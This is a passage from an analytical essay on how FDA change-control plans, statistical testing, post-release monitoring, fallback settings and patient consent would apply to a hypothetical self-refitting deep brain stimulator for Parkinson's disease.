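The FDA might not accept a trial of the weekly refitting procedure in place of a test of each new model. Its guidance recommends comparing each modified device with the original and with the previous version, and a trial of the procedure can't do that for one patient's 37th model. The manufacturer could reply that its plan lists the weekly refit as a single modification, which the trial does test. Such a trial seems the most honest way to test the refits, since the alternative is a weekly check that has little chance of detecting harm. The weekly checks would still be needed to catch software faults and missing data, but the manufacturer should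 not present them as evidence that each new model is safe and effective.

### Does a test under the plan need an IDE?

Some of these tests expose patients to settings or software that the FDA has not reviewed individually. At the FDA's January 2025 webinar, Erin Odor, who works for an institutional review board (a committee that oversees research on people), asked whether such tests would be exempt from the IDE rules if they followed an authorized plan.

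Aneesh Deoras, who helps lead an FDA team on heart devices, said that whether testing a change requires an investigational device exemption (IDE) would depend on the device and the data. He expected most of these studies to pose no significant risk, and so to need a review board's involvement but not an IDE. He added that a change whose testing did require an IDE would probably be "so significant that it really wouldn't be eligible for a PCCP" (predetermined change control plan). He advised manufacturers to ask their own review team.

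This was an unprepared answer at a public event, not FDA policy. In the guidance, the FDA leaves the question open by asking manufacturers whether their data collection complies with any applicable IDE regulations. But the answer is consistent with the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices, which would generally exclude from a plan any changes that may need new clinical data.

Crossover tests provide the most convincing evidence about an update, but a brain stimulator can cause serious harm, so a crossover study of the example device may well count as significant risk and require an investigational device exemption (IDE). Medtronic ran ADAPT-PD under an IDE even though the participants already had approved implants. If an update needed a similar study, by Deoras's reasoning it would probably not belong in the plan.

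Comparing 2.5 with 2.6 mA during a visit, when the clinician has already approved both, is close to ordinary programming, but sending patients home for a month with an unreleased scoring model is much more like an investigation. The manufacturer would do best to run the trial of its learning procedure under an IDE before approval. The plan could then rely on stored recordings, simulation, shadow running and brief comparisons between settings that a clinician could try at a normal visit.

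## Judging the combined effect of many updates

The tests in the Modification Protocol judge one update at a time. In the Impact Assessment, the third part of the plan, the manufacturer has to explain what the updates do together. The FDA's guidance asks the manufacturer to:

1. compare the device with each change made on its own to the device with no changes;
2. discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including harm and unintended bias;
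3. explain how the tests in the protocol keep the device safe and effective;
4. discuss how making one change affects another;
5. describe the cumulative effect of making all the changes.

For an ordinary plan with three changes, there are only eight possible devices to consider, from the one with no changes to the one with all three. The example device's plan also has three entries, and the first three items on the list are manageable:

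| | Weekly refit | Yearly retraining | New microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Refitted models against a steady 2.5 mA | New scoring model against the first one | New phone against the phones in the original trial |
| Benefit | Treatment follows the disease and medication | Weekly scores are less noisy | Patients can replace their phones |
| Risk of harm | A current that slurs speech or leaves the limbs stiff | Scores shift in every patient at once | A new phone looks like a change in the patient |
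| Risk of bias | Worse models for people who make few calls | Worse scores for languages with few recordings | Engineers test expensive phones first |
| Main safeguard | Trial of the learning procedure | Test patients from other clinics | Recordings on both phones at once |

The original device has no scores yet, so it holds the current at 2.5 mA. But weekly refits keep changing each patient's model, so there is no single updated version to compare with the original. The manufacturer would have to choose a typical point for the comparison, such as patients' models after six months of refits.

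In its guidance, the FDA also asks about effects on hardware. Raising the current from 2.5 to 3.0 mA increases the energy delivered to the tissue by about 44%, since energy rises with the square of the current. If refits tend to raise the current, batteries will run down sooner, and some patients will need replacement surgery earlier.

### How the three changes interact

Retraining the scoring model affects every patient's response model. Suppose a patient's past scores predict a score of 73.0 at 2.5 mA and 72.8 at 2.9 mA. The new scoring model rates all her recordings half a point higher, which is within the plan's limit. If the software keeps her old scores and combines them with the new ones, only recordings made from now on get the extra half point. A few months at 2.9 mA could then make that setting look better than 2.5 mA, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

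The manufacturer can prevent this by storing the measured speech and tapping features, rescoring each patient's whole history with the new model, and rebuilding the response models from the new scores. But one global change then replaces every patient's local model at once. The plan has to list that rebuild because its entry for weekly refits covers only a week's new data.

Retraining also affects the safety check. The protocol requires retraining to cut the noise in weekly scores by at least 10%, for instance from 5 points to 4.5, but the response models still assume 5. This makes them slightly too cautious until the figure is corrected, which lets more settings pass the check. An engineer reading either entry alone would probably miss this effect.

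New phones can interact with both of the other changes. If a patient replaces her phone in the week her current rises to 2.6 mA, the software will attribute the phone's effect on the scores to the current. A phone that passed its test under one scoring model might also shift the scores more under a new model that gives more weight to jitter.

Small changes between phones can also add up. Each new model may shift a speech feature by up to a quarter of levodopa's average effect. If engineers compare each phone with the last one they approved, four approvals in a year could shift jitter by 0.08, the full effect of the dose in the German study by Thies and colleagues. Comparing every phone with the original ones would keep the total shift within a quarter of that effect.

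### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual loss bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the risk is greater for software because updates are quick and easy to release.

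Suppose an update passes if its test can rule out a loss of 1 point or more compared with the previous version, and the test measures the loss with a standard error of 0.2 points. An update with a true loss of 0.3 points will pass about 94% of the time. After 52 such updates, a patient's score of 73 has fallen by 15.6 points to 57.4. A weekly test in one patient would be much less precise, so it would need a wider margin, which could let through larger losses.

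Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for approving updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. One policy was to approve every update, and another was to approve none. The other four required an update to be better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

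In one simulation, the developer proposed versions that got gradually worse, each losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. In another, the versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs:

| Policy | What an update must match | Gradual decline: updates approved | Final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Final sensitivity |
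|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | Not reported | Not reported | 98 | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version, within a fixed error allowance | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but clear improvements add to the allowance | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

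Under the Reset policy, sensitivity fell by 7 points over about nine approvals, and specificity fell by nearly as much. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly when performance rose and fell across versions. Once the software had improved, the original was easy to match, so Baseline approved versions that were worse than the one already in use. Comparing with only one earlier version, whether the first or the latest, can therefore miss a decline in performance.

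A third simulation is closer to the example device, because the developer kept refitting the same model as data accumulated. Most updates were improvements, and every policy that allowed them ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, compared with 57% for Fixed. The stricter policies took longer to reach that level. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% for BAC and 92.2% for Blind.

### The error allowance

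Repeated testing creates a separate problem even if losses don't build up. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unacceptable update. If 52 unacceptable updates go through independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

and on average 2.6 will pass. A patient's weekly refits aren't independent, since each reuses nearly all the data behind the one before. This makes at least one error somewhat less likely, but an error that does get through may last for many weeks.

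The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance by the number of tests, so each of the 52 updates gets about 0.1%. This keeps the overall chance of an error at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

Lowering the error rate reduces statistical power, the chance of passing an update that should pass. In the earlier crossover test, with a 3-point margin and a standard deviation of 6 points, a 5% error rate requires 35 pairs of ratings to give an equally good model a 90% chance of passing. A 0.1% error rate requires 77 pairs. If the manufacturer still collects only 35, an equally good model will pass 44% of the time.

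A manufacturer can also divide the allowance unevenly, giving 2.5% to the first update, 1.25% to the next, and half as much each time after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. But the tenth update would get only 0.005%, and almost nothing could pass after that. BAC avoids this by returning each update's allowance after 15 rounds, so it limits errors within a moving period rather than over the device's whole life. Feng and colleagues found no way to control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

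Later work recovers some of the lost power. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied developers who test many updates on the same data. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA, including Nicholas Petrick, the panelist from the agency's webinar. In one simulation, a developer used each pass or fail result to search for weaknesses in a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every update was worse. With a 10% error rate per test and no correction, the developer still got at least one of 50 updates approved as more accurate in 75% of runs.

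Dividing the allowance prevented this but also blocked good updates. In a second simulation, with 15 tests of mostly beneficial updates, this method approved only two updates on average. Passing on the allowance from each approved update to later tests raised the average to 4.5. The best method averaged 5.5. It also required the developer to specify in advance exactly how a hypothetical series of updates would be made, and took into account how closely the real updates resembled that series.

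That last method might suit the yearly retraining, which follows a written protocol and could reuse test patients. It would help less with the weekly refits, which also follow a fixed procedure, because one patient supplies too little data for even a single good test.

### When the original version is out of reach

The FDA advises comparing each new version with both the original and the latest, which addresses the weaknesses of Reset and Baseline. In the example where each update loses 0.3 points, comparing with the original would give the second update a 52% chance of passing and the third a 7% chance. The total loss would probably stop near 1 point instead of reaching 15.6.

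Engineers can do this for the scoring model by running the first version on this year's recordings. The response model is different because it affects the patient's condition. The manufacturer knows how the patient did on the original version two years ago, but her disease has progressed since then and her medication may have changed. Her brain may also have adapted to the stimulation. Consider two patients with invented scores:

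| | Patient whose disease has progressed | Patient with better medication |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, two years ago | 73 | 73 |
| Current version, today | 66 | 76 |
| Original version, if tried today | 62 | 80 |
| Apparent effect of the updates | −7 | +3 |
| Real effect of the updates | +4 | −4 |

The manufacturer's records contain only the first two rows of scores, which make the updates seem harmful to the patient they helped and helpful to the one they harmed. The plan's stopping rule has the same flaw. It stops refits when a patient's score falls more than 5 points below her baseline, so it would stop them for the patient who benefits and let them continue for the patient they harm.

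The framework assumes that the original version remains available for comparison. But for a response model used in one patient, nobody knows how the original would perform today without trying it again.

The statistical methods don't remove this difficulty. Feng and colleagues left out devices that treat patients, and their error control also depends on the ranking of versions staying fairly constant. When they let the ranking change often, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% with no updates.

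Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, describes software that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates as conditions change. The software may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed and known penalty. If conditions change gradually, this option keeps the average error below a set limit. The example device could hold 2.5 mA instead of declining to predict, but the penalty would not be fixed, because 2.5 mA may suit the patient less well each year. Feng also excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the treatment.

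### Going back to the original settings

The manufacturer could still compare the updated model with the original settings by returning patients to those settings from time to time. Suppose that twice a year, a patient spends four weeks at the original 2.5 mA and four weeks on her latest model, in random order. She would spend eight weeks a year on settings that may be worse for her. A sudden return could itself cause harm, so the device would have to change the current slowly.

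This control is weak for a single patient. With weekly noise of 5 points, the difference between two four-week averages has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a difference of less than about 7 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Some symptoms would also reflect the previous current for much of the four weeks. If her brain has adapted to stronger stimulation, the comparison would show how she does at 2.5 mA after two years of refits, not how she would have done if she had stayed at 2.5 mA.

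The same test is powerful across many patients. If 1,000 patients each do it once, and the real effect of refits varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated average effect has a standard error of about 0.2 points. If refits were gradually making patients worse, the manufacturer would find out within a year or so and could stop refits for everyone. But patients who are doing well might refuse to take part, which would make refits look less useful than they are.

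The clinician also rechecks the fallback every six months and may raise it from 2.5 to 2.7 mA. The new fallback is better for the patient, and it would be wrong to return her to 2.5 mA just to keep the statistical comparison consistent. But after the change, the comparison is no longer with the device the FDA approved.

Periodic returns seem worth including in the plan for a random sample of consenting patients, to check the learning procedure. They are too imprecise for deciding whether a particular patient should keep her current model.

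### Half a million models a year

If 10,000 patients use the device, weekly refits produce 520,000 fitted models a year. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 43,000 hours, or roughly 22 full-time staff. A company could afford that, but in five minutes a reviewer could check little beyond the limits, which software already checks more reliably.

The manufacturer also cannot control the chance of even one error among so many models, because dividing a 5% error allowance by 520,000 would require about 170 pairs of ratings for each weekly refit. A more realistic aim is to limit the share of bad refits. But if 1% of refits are harmful and the weekly check catches 95% of those, which is far better than it could really do, 260 harmful models a year would still reach patients.

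The manufacturer can assess the models' outputs more easily than the models themselves because each model, however many there are, selects one of 11 currents. The Impact Assessment can examine what harm each current might do, how long a patient could remain on it before a limit takes effect, and what happens if the phone changes or a new scoring model is introduced at the same time. The manufacturer can simulate many of these combinations before approval.

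After approval, the manufacturer can track all patients. If the share at the 3.0 mA limit rises from 4% to 12% in a year, someone should investigate, although the rise could also be due to patients getting older. The manufacturer can also compare the effect of refits in different groups, such as people who live alone and make few calls. With 500 patients from such a group in the periodic comparison, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, small enough to detect a bias that would not show up in the overall average.

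Clinicians could also examine a random sample of patients each year. But if they found no harm from refits in 300 patients, the true rate of harm could still be close to 1%. At that rate, the updates would have made treatment worse for almost 100 of 10,000 patients, and the sample would not identify them.

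## Release, monitoring and return to earlier settings

The search for patients harmed by updates takes place after release. The Modification Protocol covers this period in a part the FDA calls "update procedures," which describes how the manufacturer will deliver a new version to the device, what it will tell users, and what it will monitor afterward.

### Releasing the yearly update

The FDA's recommendations suit the yearly retraining of the scoring model fairly well. The manufacturer should explain how it will install the update and tell users about differences in performance. It should also make sure the labeling (the instructions and other information supplied with the device) matches the version each user has. If the labeling lists a change that a device hasn't received, the device may count as misbranded. A new version needs a new unique device identifier, the code that hospitals and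 regulators use to trace a product.

According to Innolitics' transcript, the labeling should state from the start that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorized PCCP, and that its performance, inputs or use may change. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the supporting data and the current performance. A release note for the example device might read: "Scoring model 3 replaces model 2. Weekly scores vary about 10% less. Your earlier scores may change by up to half a point. Your stimulation will not change today."

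The FDA gives the example of installing an automatic update when the device is not in use, but a stimulator for Parkinson's normally runs day and night. The implant should therefore keep stimulation at the same strength while the phone installs the new model. The software should then test its alarms and its fallback before it changes the setting.

The manufacturer could also release the model in stages, to 20 patients for two months, then to 200, then to everyone. If none of the first 20 has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. If none of the 200 does, the rate is probably below 1.5%.

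### Notices and labels for weekly refits

The same procedure does not work for the weekly refits. Each patient would get 52 release notes a year, most of them about revised predictions that did not change the stimulation current. Patients would soon stop reading them, including the few that mattered. If every refit counted as a new version, 1,000 patients would need 52,000 device identifiers a year. The labeling also could not summarize each model's performance, because a week is too short to measure how well one patient's model works.

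The FDA has not settled how labeling should inform users of automatic changes or what notice users should get if a device malfunctions. Guerrieri's November 2025 slides on generative AI for mental health list both as matters to consider.

One solution is to describe the refitting procedure and its limits in the labeling, since these stay the same from week to week. The device identifier would then change only when the scoring model or program code changes. The guidance doesn't say whether this is acceptable, so the manufacturer would need the FDA's agreement.

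For each weekly refit, a change log would record the date, the number of usable calls and tapping tests, the result of the checks, the old and new strengths, and the version of the scoring model. The implant should store the recent entries itself, so that any clinic with a programmer can read them even if the patient has lost her phone.

Notices would then depend on what happened to the patient's treatment:

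| Event | Patient | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Refit, same strength | Log entry only | Log entry only |
| Strength changes by 0.1 mA | Message that day | Monthly summary |
| Strength is 0.2 mA or more from the last setting a clinician accepted | Message that day | Review within a week |
| New scoring model | Release note a month ahead | Release note and training |

In the third case, the clinician would look at the log, call the patient, and either accept the new strength or restore the old one. If nobody responded within the week, the device would go back to the accepted setting by itself. This rule would keep small weekly changes from adding up to a large change that no clinician had seen.

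Telling patients about each change can bias their ratings. A patient who knows that her current went up this morning may expect to feel better and so rate her day higher. The phone could reduce this effect by collecting her rating before it shows the message.

### Declining an update

The FDA asks manufacturers whether users can read the new labeling before an update and whether they can opt out, but it does not require an opt-out. Offering one would not breach the plan, because the FDA does not count it as a deviation when a manufacturer chooses not to make a planned change.

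The manufacturer can easily offer an alternative to the weekly refits, in which the software freezes the patient's model and her clinician picks the stimulation strength. Section 515C makes this option easier to defend because it requires the device to be safe and effective without any refits.

Letting patients opt out of the yearly update is harder to support. After five years, patients could be using six different scoring models, and the manufacturer would have to test every new phone with each of them. The manufacturer could reasonably let patients refuse learning altogether or postpone a new scoring model for a few months, but not keep an old one forever. Security fixes should be separate from both, so that a patient who distrusts the learning can refuse it and still get the fixes.

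### Linking harm to a version

The FDA also asks how a manufacturer will track adverse events for different updates. If all patients receive the same version, the manufacturer can compare the rate of falls before and after its release. A weekly refit applies to one patient for one week, so too few events occur under any one version to estimate a rate.

The timing of an event also doesn't show which setting, if any, caused it. Suppose a patient falls three days after her stimulation strength rose to 2.7 mA. The fall could be due to the new strength, to the 2.6 mA she received for the month before, or to something unrelated, such as a loose rug. Each report should therefore include at least eight weeks of the log.

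The manufacturer can pool weeks that have something in common. Suppose 1,000 patients provide 52,000 patient-weeks in a year, and the current rose in 10,000 of them. If patients fell in 3% of those weeks and in 2% of the others, the difference would be more than five times its standard error. But it wouldn't prove that the increases caused the falls, because the software tends to raise the current when patients are already doing badly. A fairer comparison group would be weeks when the software proposed an increase but the manufacturer's system randomly delayed it by a week.

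The manufacturer could use recall notices and adverse-event reports for adaptive stimulators already on sale to learn which faults to look for. These records are a poor basis for estimating how often faults occur, because clinics don't report every event and the reports don't include the number of people using the adaptive feature.

The protocol should also state when the manufacturer will withdraw an update. For example, it could withdraw a new scoring model if the rate of stimulation-related events among the first 200 patients is at least 50% higher than with the old version. The plan needs to include the return to the old version. The manufacturer could then stop the harm while the FDA reviewed a repair, even if the FDA finalizes its 2024 draft guidance, which would generally keep safety repairs out of a plan. The manufacturer generally has to report to the FDA any correction made to reduce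 a risk to health, even one that only restores older software.

### What to monitor besides the voice

Under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices, a monitoring plan would cover how to detect changes in performance, investigate their causes and respond to them. Yoo and Bailey describe the agency's later request for advice on which findings should trigger a response in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025, and manufacturers still largely choose the triggers themselves.

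A monitor that used only the voice would miss most of the harm a voice-driven controller can do. The controller moves away from any setting that lowers the voice score, so the voice sounds fine at most of the harmful settings that remain. In the earlier example, lowering the current to 2.0 mA helped the patient's voice but made her movement worse, and a voice monitor would have recorded an improvement. Adding finger tapping to the monitor helps, but the example device optimizes that as well.

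Even without a learning controller, one symptom can improve while another gets worse. *Probabilistic mapping of tremor control and gait ataxia risk* followed 73 people with essential tremor. Stimulation cut their average tremor score from 23.3 to 12.5, but their score for poor coordination rose from 1.2 to 3.0, and eight people developed severe gait problems. Software that measured only hand tremor would have recorded success in most of them.

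The voice can also decline when other symptoms are well controlled. In *Parkinson’s Disease Motor Subtypes Show Different Responses to Long-Term Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation*, patients on medication and stimulation had 64% to 90% less tremor about five years after surgery than before it, but their speech, gait and balance had worsened. In such patients, a voice alarm might sound for years even if nothing is wrong with the settings.

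The example device therefore needs signals that its controller doesn't use. These rules are illustrative:

| Signal | Alarm rule | Device's response | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered current | Below the programmed strength | Warns the patient | On-call clinician, at once |
| Help button | Patient or caregiver presses it | Returns to the last accepted setting | On-call clinician, at once |
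| Daily question: better, same or worse than usual? | "Worse" on four days out of seven | Stops refits | Clinic, next working day |
| Falls | Two in a week | Stops refits | Clinic, next working day |
| Strength at 2.0 or 3.0 mA | 14 days in a row | Stops refits | Clinic, within a week |

The daily question would create most of the clinics' work. If a stable patient answers "worse" on 20% of days, the rule will raise a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or 33 times a week among 1,000 patients. If a deteriorating patient answers "worse" on 70% of days, the rule will catch 87% of those weeks. With five deteriorating patients a week, about one alarm in nine would be real. At 15 minutes a call, the clinics would together spend roughly nine hours a week on these alarms, which seems manageable. But bad days tend to come in runs, so the actual number of false alarms would be higher.

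### Who responds at night

An emergency doctor probably can't read the log, and the manufacturer's technical staff, who can read it overnight, don't treat patients. The phone and a printed card should therefore show the present stimulation strength, the last accepted setting, the neurologist's number and a warning that stopping stimulation can cause an emergency.

The manufacturer can also prevent some night calls by having the software change the strength only on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday mornings. Immediate side effects will then usually appear while the clinic is open.

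A sudden loss of stimulation needs an answer within the hour, but most problems caused by a weekly refit can wait longer because the stimulation strength can rise by only 0.1 mA a day. The on-call service has to be able to tell the two apart, and the manufacturer should test this with practice calls before release.

### How quickly symptoms return

A plan to withdraw updates relies on the patient recovering once the old software is back. Some evidence supports this for short periods. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease* describes patients who stopped their drugs, and their stimulators if they had them, for a week at a time. Most got gradually worse, but they typically felt normal again within a week of restarting treatment.

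In other conditions, symptoms follow a different course after stimulation stops. In *Unravelling delayed therapy escape after thalamic deep brain stimulation for essential tremor*, a study of 12 patients whose treatment had lost its effect, tremor rebounded as soon as the stimulator was turned off. The rebound had passed by 72 hours, but tremor was still worse than with stimulation. Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues (2021), in *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, found that symptoms in 12 patients partly returned at once and reached their pre-surgery level within two days.

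These results affect how long the manufacturer should wait before judging a return to old settings. A clinician who examines a tremor patient an hour after the change might see the rebound and conclude that the old setting was worse. For Parkinson's, a same-day examination could miss most of the decline.

All three studies involved switching stimulation off. Going from 2.8 back to 2.5 mA is a much smaller change that patients may hardly notice, and it should not be assumed to carry the same risks.

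### When stopping becomes an emergency

Stopping stimulation completely can be dangerous. In DBS withdrawal syndrome, a patient becomes severely stiff and immobile, often with fever, confusion and trouble swallowing. The German neurology guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* puts the onset within hours to days after the stimulator fails in a long-term DBS patient. Adjusting the drugs is not enough, and patients recover once stimulation resumes. The guideline rates its evidence as weak because it comes from case reports and small series.

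*Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the risk. It covers 210 patients, 28 of whom had a stimulator battery shut down. Most of the 28 stayed stable or had only a temporary worsening of movement, but three needed intensive care. The paper reports this as 1.4% of all patients, but the relevant figure for a patient whose stimulator has just stopped is three in 28, or 11%. With so few cases, the true risk could be anywhere from about 2% to 28%.

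Researchers don't agree on who is vulnerable. An earlier comparison suggested that older patients with longer disease and more years of stimulation are. One explanation is that the brain comes to depend on stimulation, so that drugs can no longer make up for its loss. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues consider their results consistent with this idea, but three severe cases can't confirm it. The patients' drug doses before surgery also showed no pattern.

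Some patients can stop stimulation safely. *Risk‐Benefit Considerations in Deep Brain Stimulation Discontinuation for Late‐Stage Parkinson's Disease* reports that patients who were getting little benefit, and whose settings had been stable for longer, were more likely to manage on medication alone. In a few patients, stimulation had been causing speech or balance problems. Patients with the example device would rarely have stable settings, so this evidence is less reassuring for them.

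### Old software, changed patient

Even a gradual return to old settings may not restore the patient's earlier condition. Suppose the software raises the current from 2.5 to 2.9 mA over a year, and the neurologist responds by cutting the patient's levodopa from 800 to 600 mg a day. If a fault then leads the manufacturer to restore last year's model and 2.5 mA, the patient will be back on last year's stimulation but with 200 mg less levodopa a day. Anyone who restores old settings therefore has to check the patient's prescriptions too.

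The disease also progresses, so giving a patient her first-year settings in the fifth year would not bring back her first-year condition. In *Long-Term Effects of Subthalamic Stimulation on Motor Symptoms and Quality of Life*, patients with stimulation on and no medication had motor scores 37% better at one year than before surgery, and 23% better at five years. Axial symptoms, which affect the midline of the body, were 22% better at one year but worse than before surgery at five, although a separate score for posture and gait was still better.

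It is less certain whether stimulation itself leaves a lasting change. *Revisiting the L-Dopa Response as a Predictor of Motor Outcomes* compared patients before surgery and after it with the stimulator off, both times without medication. Total motor scores were about the same. But patients with leads in the subthalamic nucleus had less tremor than before (8.0 points, down from 11.1), and those with leads in the globus pallidus were slower (24.9 points, up from 20.4). Disease progression could explain the slowness. The reduced tremor might come from the surgery, or from effects of stimulation that had not yet worn off.

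The clearest lasting benefits are in dystonia. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five patients whose improvement lasted after stimulation ended, with a median follow-up of 18 months. Doctors had stopped stimulation in four of them because they had been well for a long time, so these patients are not typical. Still, they show that the effects of years of stimulation can persist in some people after it stops, and harmful effects might persist too.

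### Choosing a fallback

The example device could fall back in three ways:

| | Last accepted setting | Fixed 2.5 mA | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | An update that seems to be doing harm | A corrupted log or an unreliable phone | A fault that makes stimulation itself dangerous |
| Main weakness | Medication may have changed since | May suit the patient less each year | Symptoms return, with a risk of withdrawal |
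| Where | At home | At home | In hospital if possible |

The last accepted setting should usually be the first one to return to. If a patient is at 2.9 mA and her clinician accepted 2.7 mA in March, returning to 2.7 mA is a smaller change than dropping to 2.5 mA, and both she and the clinician know how she did at 2.7 mA. The accepted setting should expire as a fallback after six months, or sooner if her medication changes.

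The fixed fallback is for when the software's own records can't be relied on. The implant has to store it separately and be able to access it without the phone. The fallback resembles the pause in Medtronic's stimulator, except that the example device would also switch to it automatically.

If the model fails or can't be trusted, the software should stop adapting the stimulation but never switch it off, because the patient still needs the treatment. The patient and clinician must still be able to switch the stimulator off by hand.

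### Failures particular to an implant

If the patient loses her phone, the example device loses its recordings, its daily question and its help button. The implant should keep the present stimulation strength for a few days, in case the phone turns up, and then move to the last accepted setting. She also needs a separate controller so that she can still pause or adjust stimulation if her phone breaks. The FDA's summary for Medtronic's system excludes patients who can't operate the control device and have nobody to help them.

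A learning controller makes battery depletion less predictable. The German guideline summary *Diagnosis and treatment of Parkinson´s disease* recommends checking the battery every three to six months. Suppose a clinic finds six months of charge left at 2.5 mA, and the software then raises the current to 3.0 mA. If stimulation accounts for nearly all the power used, the battery will last just over four months and could run out before the next check. The software should recalculate the remaining life after every change, warn the clinic early, and stop raising the current once the battery is low.

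An intruder could send false commands to the implant or tamper with the data the model learns from. The clinician-set range blocks the worst commands, and the implant can refuse any software without the manufacturer's digital signature. Tampering with the data is harder to detect. For example, someone could delete a patient's worst calls and so change the stimulation current without exceeding its limits. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent the malicious addition or deletion of data, and for this device the answer must cover data on the patient's phone.

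If the manufacturer closes, the implants will keep working for a time, but nobody will be responsible for testing new phones, fixing security flaws, answering alarms or carrying out the plan. The software could require regular confirmation from the monitoring service. If none arrived for 30 days, it would stop refitting and return to the last accepted setting. Clinics would still need a working programmer and, eventually, a compatible replacement generator. Before the first sale, the manufacturer could deposit its software and technical documents with an independent body, along with money to keep basic support running.

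### Consent to changes nobody can name

A patient can give informed consent to the procedure that produces her models, but not to her 37th model itself, because nobody knows what it will be. The consent form can list the 11 possible strengths and the speed limit, and explain what the score measures and leaves out, who watches the alarms, and how to stop the learning.

This consent is weaker than agreeing to a particular setting, so it should not last indefinitely. The clinician could ask the patient to renew it at the six-monthly check of the range, using the log to show what the software has done. A new goal, such as giving the voice more weight, would need fresh consent even if the current stayed within its limits.

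Parkinson's can also impair thinking, and a patient who understood the arrangement at 62 may no longer understand it at 72. She could name someone in advance to decide for her if that happens, and state whether she would then want the device to keep learning or stay at a fixed setting.

The software records only the patient's side of a call, but a speakerphone or an open microphone will also pick up her family, who have not agreed to take part in her treatment. Some US states require everyone on a call to consent before anyone records it. The phone could analyze the sound immediately, keep only measurements such as pitch variation and pause length, and delete the audio. These measurements would be enough for the weekly refits and for rescoring a patient's history, because the speech features stay fixed.

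Deleting the audio makes errors harder to investigate, since nobody could later check whether the software had mistakenly measured the husband's voice. Volunteers could agree separately to supply recordings for retraining and fault-finding. Having the patient read a passage aloud each day would avoid most of the problem. The main drawback is that the patient has to remember to do it.

### Mood, impulsivity and sense of agency

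The brain circuits that DBS targets also handle emotion and thinking, as *Fundamentals of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in clinical practice* explains. A change in current could therefore affect how a patient feels or behaves.

Changes in mood and thinking after surgery are hard to interpret. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor*, 18.8% of patients needed new antidepressants after surgery and 8.3% needed new antipsychotics, while 6.3% stopped taking antidepressants. Their average dose of Parkinson's medication fell by 38.5% over the same period, and a cut of that size can lower mood by itself. *Eight‐year follow‐up outcome of subthalamic deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* found that scores for thinking, behavior and mood got worse from the fifth year, but the study had only ten patients, and the disease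 itself can cause the same decline.

Impulsive behavior, such as gambling or reckless spending, is also hard to trace to a cause. Dopamine drugs can cause it, so a lower dose after surgery may help. But stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus may make some patients decide too hastily. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger.

Ethicists also disagree about how these devices affect the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions. Some worry that a device weakens it by altering mood without the patient's knowledge. Others reply that untreated Parkinson's takes away far more control, and that reports of lost agency come mostly from interviews and individual cases. A stimulator that retunes itself strengthens the first group's case, because a patient who feels unlike herself can't tell whether the cause is something in her life or a recent change in the device's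 settings.

Relying on the voice score could make a mood problem worse. People in an elated, overactive state tend to speak loudly and quickly, with lively pitch and few pauses, and the scoring model treats similar speech as improvement. If 2.9 mA made a patient elated, the software might rate it as her best setting and keep her there. She might also think it was her best setting, since people in that state often feel very well. Monitoring should therefore include a short mood questionnaire and, with the patient's permission, regularly asking someone who knows her how she seems.
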